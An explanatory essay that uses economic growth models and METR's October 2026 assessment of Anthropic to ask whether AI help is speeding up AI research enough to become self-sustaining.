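Growth in compute and staff could explain most of the progress without any help from AI. According to figures Cunningham and colleagues collected, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. As a rough average, they assume that research inputs triple every year. One common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency also triples every year.

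If research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, Jones's formula gives a β of 1 (with λ at 1), and growing research inputs account for all the progress in algorithms. Tripling every year is a continuous growth rate of about 1.1, so if the inputs stopped growing, the rate of progress would halve in 1/1.1 years, or about 11 months.

Some algorithmic progress may depend on having more chips. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version, capability equals training compute (*T*) multiplied by the smaller of *T* and algorithmic efficiency (*A*). With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more until the company buys more chips. Alternatively, researchers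 may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips, which would be a case of induced innovation.

New methods can also speed up every laboratory at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many standard tests into one scale. The best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted three measures of progress better than the alternatives, although several accelerating curves also fitted well.

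The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted that this faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizeable share of compute spending. A company can raise that share from 1 to 10 per cent, but it can't repeat that tenfold increase many times.

Even a sudden jump in AI capabilities may owe little to help from AI. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation of the unusually large improvement in Mythos Preview. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and concluded that they had made the key advances without significant help from earlier AI models.

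Money connects the two explanations, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But the growth rate of total revenue can rise even if no company's growth rate does. Suppose one company has revenue of $90 million that grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has $10 million that grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. Todd describes a similar shift from OpenAI to Anthropic. AI companies also get much of their money from investors, whose enthusiasm can raise spending at every company whether or not AI is helping with the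 research.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would keep a company's chips and staff fixed while its models improved. If its research sped up, the models would be the likely cause. No leading company will stop buying chips for an experiment, but one could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with equal computing budgets. This trial would measure one part of the feedback loop, the effect of model capability on research.

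Cunningham and colleagues also suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power to see how well one can replace the other. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Companies could also publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI assistance, and what share of technical advances AI produced.

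Comparing different kinds of work within a company would be more informative than comparing companies, because companies buy similar chips, learn one another's methods and can use one another's models. If they all speed up together, the cause may be help from AI or something else they share, much as in Manski's reflection problem. If a new model is good at speeding up code but poor at designing training data, code should start improving faster soon after staff get the model, but training data should not.

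### How much research AI would have to automate

Davidson and colleagues estimated how much research AI would have to automate before growth accelerated by itself. They set β, which measures how fast proportional progress gets harder, at 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the wider economy.

A simplified version of their calculation reproduces the thresholds. Suppose AI does a share *f* of research, and 1 per cent more AI labour raises total research effort by *f* per cent. That extra effort eventually improves a technology by *f*/β per cent. Better software and better chips each increase the AI labour available, as does buying more chips. Growth accelerates if the original 1 per cent increase in AI labour leads to a further increase of more than 1 per cent.

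| Where AI does a share *f* of the work | Further AI labour from 1 per cent more | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | *f*/1 = *f* | 100 per cent (borderline) |
| Chip research | *f*/0.2 = 5*f* | 20 per cent |
| Software and chip research | *f* + 5*f* = 6*f* | 17 per cent |
| Everywhere, including production | about 7.5*f* | 13 per cent |

The last row adds two contributions that come through income. Research in the wider economy raises productivity by *f*/3.1 per cent. Once ordinary capital has caught up, output rises by 1.5 times as much, or about 0.5*f*. Automating part of production raises output by another *f*. If companies spend a constant share of output on chips, the total is *f* + 5*f* + 0.5*f* + *f*.

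The automation threshold is much lower for chip research than for software research because β is so low for chips. But barely passing it would make little difference for a long time. If AI did a quarter of chip research, with a fixed number of human researchers and chip density growing 35 per cent a year, the growth rate would take about 29 years to double. If AI did half the research, doubling would take about five years.

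Fully automated software research is borderline because each improvement adds exactly enough AI labour to offset the rising difficulty. Growth would accelerate with a β of 0.8 and fade with a β of 1.2. At exactly 1, the growth rate is proportional to the number of chips, so a company that tripled its chips would triple its rate of software progress. This acceleration would look like an intelligence explosion, but it would last only as long as the company kept buying more chips.

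### Fifteen per cent for each point

On the Epoch index, which Cunningham and colleagues use, 15 per cent more training compute raised past models' scores by about one point. They assume that a 15 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency would do the same. If β is 1, research effort has to grow as fast as algorithmic efficiency to keep progress at a constant rate. A one-point gain on the index must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for progress to accelerate without more chips or people.

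The estimated actual gain in engineers' productivity is 9 per cent per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 alongside Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run code. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 16 points higher. If AI gave engineers no benefit at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, each point multiplied their productivity by the sixteenth root of 4, or about 1.09.

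The fourfold gain comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high. Other inputs are just as uncertain. The table changes one input at a time, and its second, third and fourth rows use other estimates from their paper.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Gain estimated per point |
|---|---|---|
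| Original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
| AI speeds up only human work, a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |

The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on which estimates one trusts. The last row matters most for the future, because the value of each extra point seems to be rising. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's staff reported in October 2026 that they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best unreleased model, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, a doubling would pass the 15 per cent threshold if the new model scored less than five points higher.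 But these were informal polls of staff about their own work, and a company's research as a whole speeds up much less.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could accelerate its own development without affecting the economy to a comparable degree. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which raise economic output. The core feedback loop, in which AI helps improve AI, requires only narrow capabilities. A model can try thousands of ways to make a program run faster and check each result within minutes, but it can't test a company's ten-year strategy this way.

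Suppose the core loop and φ add up to 1.2, so progress in algorithms is accelerating. If each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms also reduces their elasticity to broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent, the total for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so progress in broad capabilities slows down.

The division isn't permanent. Narrow research could, for instance, discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help with tasks where data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first, with rapid progress in mathematics and software and slower progress in messier work.

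### An outside look at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and employs Cunningham, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team was not unanimous.

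On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would exaggerate the speedup.

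Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) points out that, with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. With Anthropic's newer, unreleased models included, a lasting change in the trend looked more likely.

METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without that help. The team was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more of their ideas.

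Doubling the pace of progress would require a remarkable change in algorithmic progress if training compute grew no faster. Suppose compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, for a combined 13.5-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years' growth into one, or about 180-fold. If compute still grew 4.5-fold, algorithmic efficiency would have to rise about 40-fold a year. These growth rates are estimates for the industry and may not fit Anthropic, and better training data could account for some of the gain. But the calculation helps explain why METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising.

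Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. This is some of the evidence that would best show how strong the loop is. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster too.

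The company's public account had been more cautious. In August it acknowledged that the speed-up from AI was considerable but said it was less than twofold. Brinsa reports that figures in the private version implied 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed its early warning threshold.

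### Why twice as fast may not be self-sustaining

Acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would happen with outside inputs fixed, and Anthropic's inputs were growing. METR's evidence that growth in training compute did not speed up is a good reason to think something else caused the acceleration, but it doesn't show that progress would continue if compute stopped growing.

A one-time boost could also double the pace temporarily. Suppose research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, β is 1, and a new model doubles research productivity but later models add nothing. The rate of algorithmic progress doubles immediately, then falls to 1.4 times the old rate after six months, 1.2 times after a year, and 1.06 times after two years, because faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner.

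To keep the pace at twice the old rate, AI's contribution must keep growing. But the loop still needn't be strong enough to sustain itself. If β is 1 and the loop has a constant strength *ℓ*, progress eventually settles at

pace with the loop = pace without it / (1 − *ℓ*)

| Loop strength | Pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
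| 1 or more | Never settles |

METR's entire plausible range, 1.3 to 3 times, is compatible with a loop below the threshold. A loop of 0.5 would double the pace of progress for as long as chips and staff kept growing, and progress would fade if that growth stopped. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply a similar strength. A gain of 9 per cent where 15 per cent is needed gives a loop of about 0.56, which would make progress about 2.3 times as fast.

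This agreement shouldn't be very reassuring, because the formula applies only after the pace has settled. A loop whose strength had recently passed 1 could also produce a doubling on its way to much faster growth. The loop's strength may also be rising. An increase from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the pace from two to ten times the old rate before the loop became self-sustaining. For anyone preparing for new capabilities, that speedup could matter more than whether the strength ever reaches 1.

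In August 2025, forecasters had considered a large acceleration possible but unlikely. Experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent. Mowshowitz draws a much stronger conclusion from METR's findings, writing that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that AI will keep taking over research tasks at the recent rate or faster, and that the remaining tasks won't hold it back.

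### Weak links in AI research

Bottlenecks, which Jones and Tonetti call *weak links*, may explain how staff could feel 12 times as productive while the company's models improved only twice as fast. Suppose AI speeds up half of all research work by a factor of 12 and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall effect on research depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two halves.

| σ | Speed of research as a whole |
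|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 3.5 times |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the economy, but no one has a reliable figure for AI research. Much AI research consists of experiments, which need computing power as well as people. In 2024, for example, OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its research compute on experiments and other work besides final training runs. AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but researchers may still have to wait for chips to run it.

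*My picture of the present in AI* estimated that making engineering 1.6 times as fast would make overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain shrinks because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of progress. If faster engineering made algorithmic progress 1.25 times as fast, and algorithms accounted for 70 per cent of the total, overall progress would be about 1.18 times as fast.

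There is also evidence that bottlenecks are looser than this suggests. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In an analysis of such figures, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, reasons that if other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could increase the amount of code only up to a limit. If that other work had taken half of engineers' time, the limit would be a doubling. An eightfold rise means either that engineers can partly substitute code for other work, or that much of the extra code isn't very useful. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

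Weak links also make Davidson and colleagues' thresholds harder to meet. Suppose AI does 20 per cent of chip research, exactly the threshold, and σ is 0.3. If AI labour doubles but can still do only the same tasks, the elasticity of research effort to AI labour falls from 0.20 to about 0.05, because those tasks no longer hold research back, and the loop becomes far too weak to meet the threshold.

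The elasticity can recover if AI takes over more tasks. To keep it at 0.20, AI's share of tasks would have to rise from 20 to 29 per cent when AI labour doubles, to 40 per cent after a second doubling and to 52 per cent after a third. This assumes that people move to the tasks AI can't yet do. Automation can therefore overcome the bottlenecks, as Jones and Tonetti think it did in much of the economy after 1950, but only if AI becomes able to do new kinds of work about as fast as it becomes cheaper at the old ones.

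In October 2026 Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still helped mainly as an assistant, with early signs of more autonomous contributions. The team saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it received more information.
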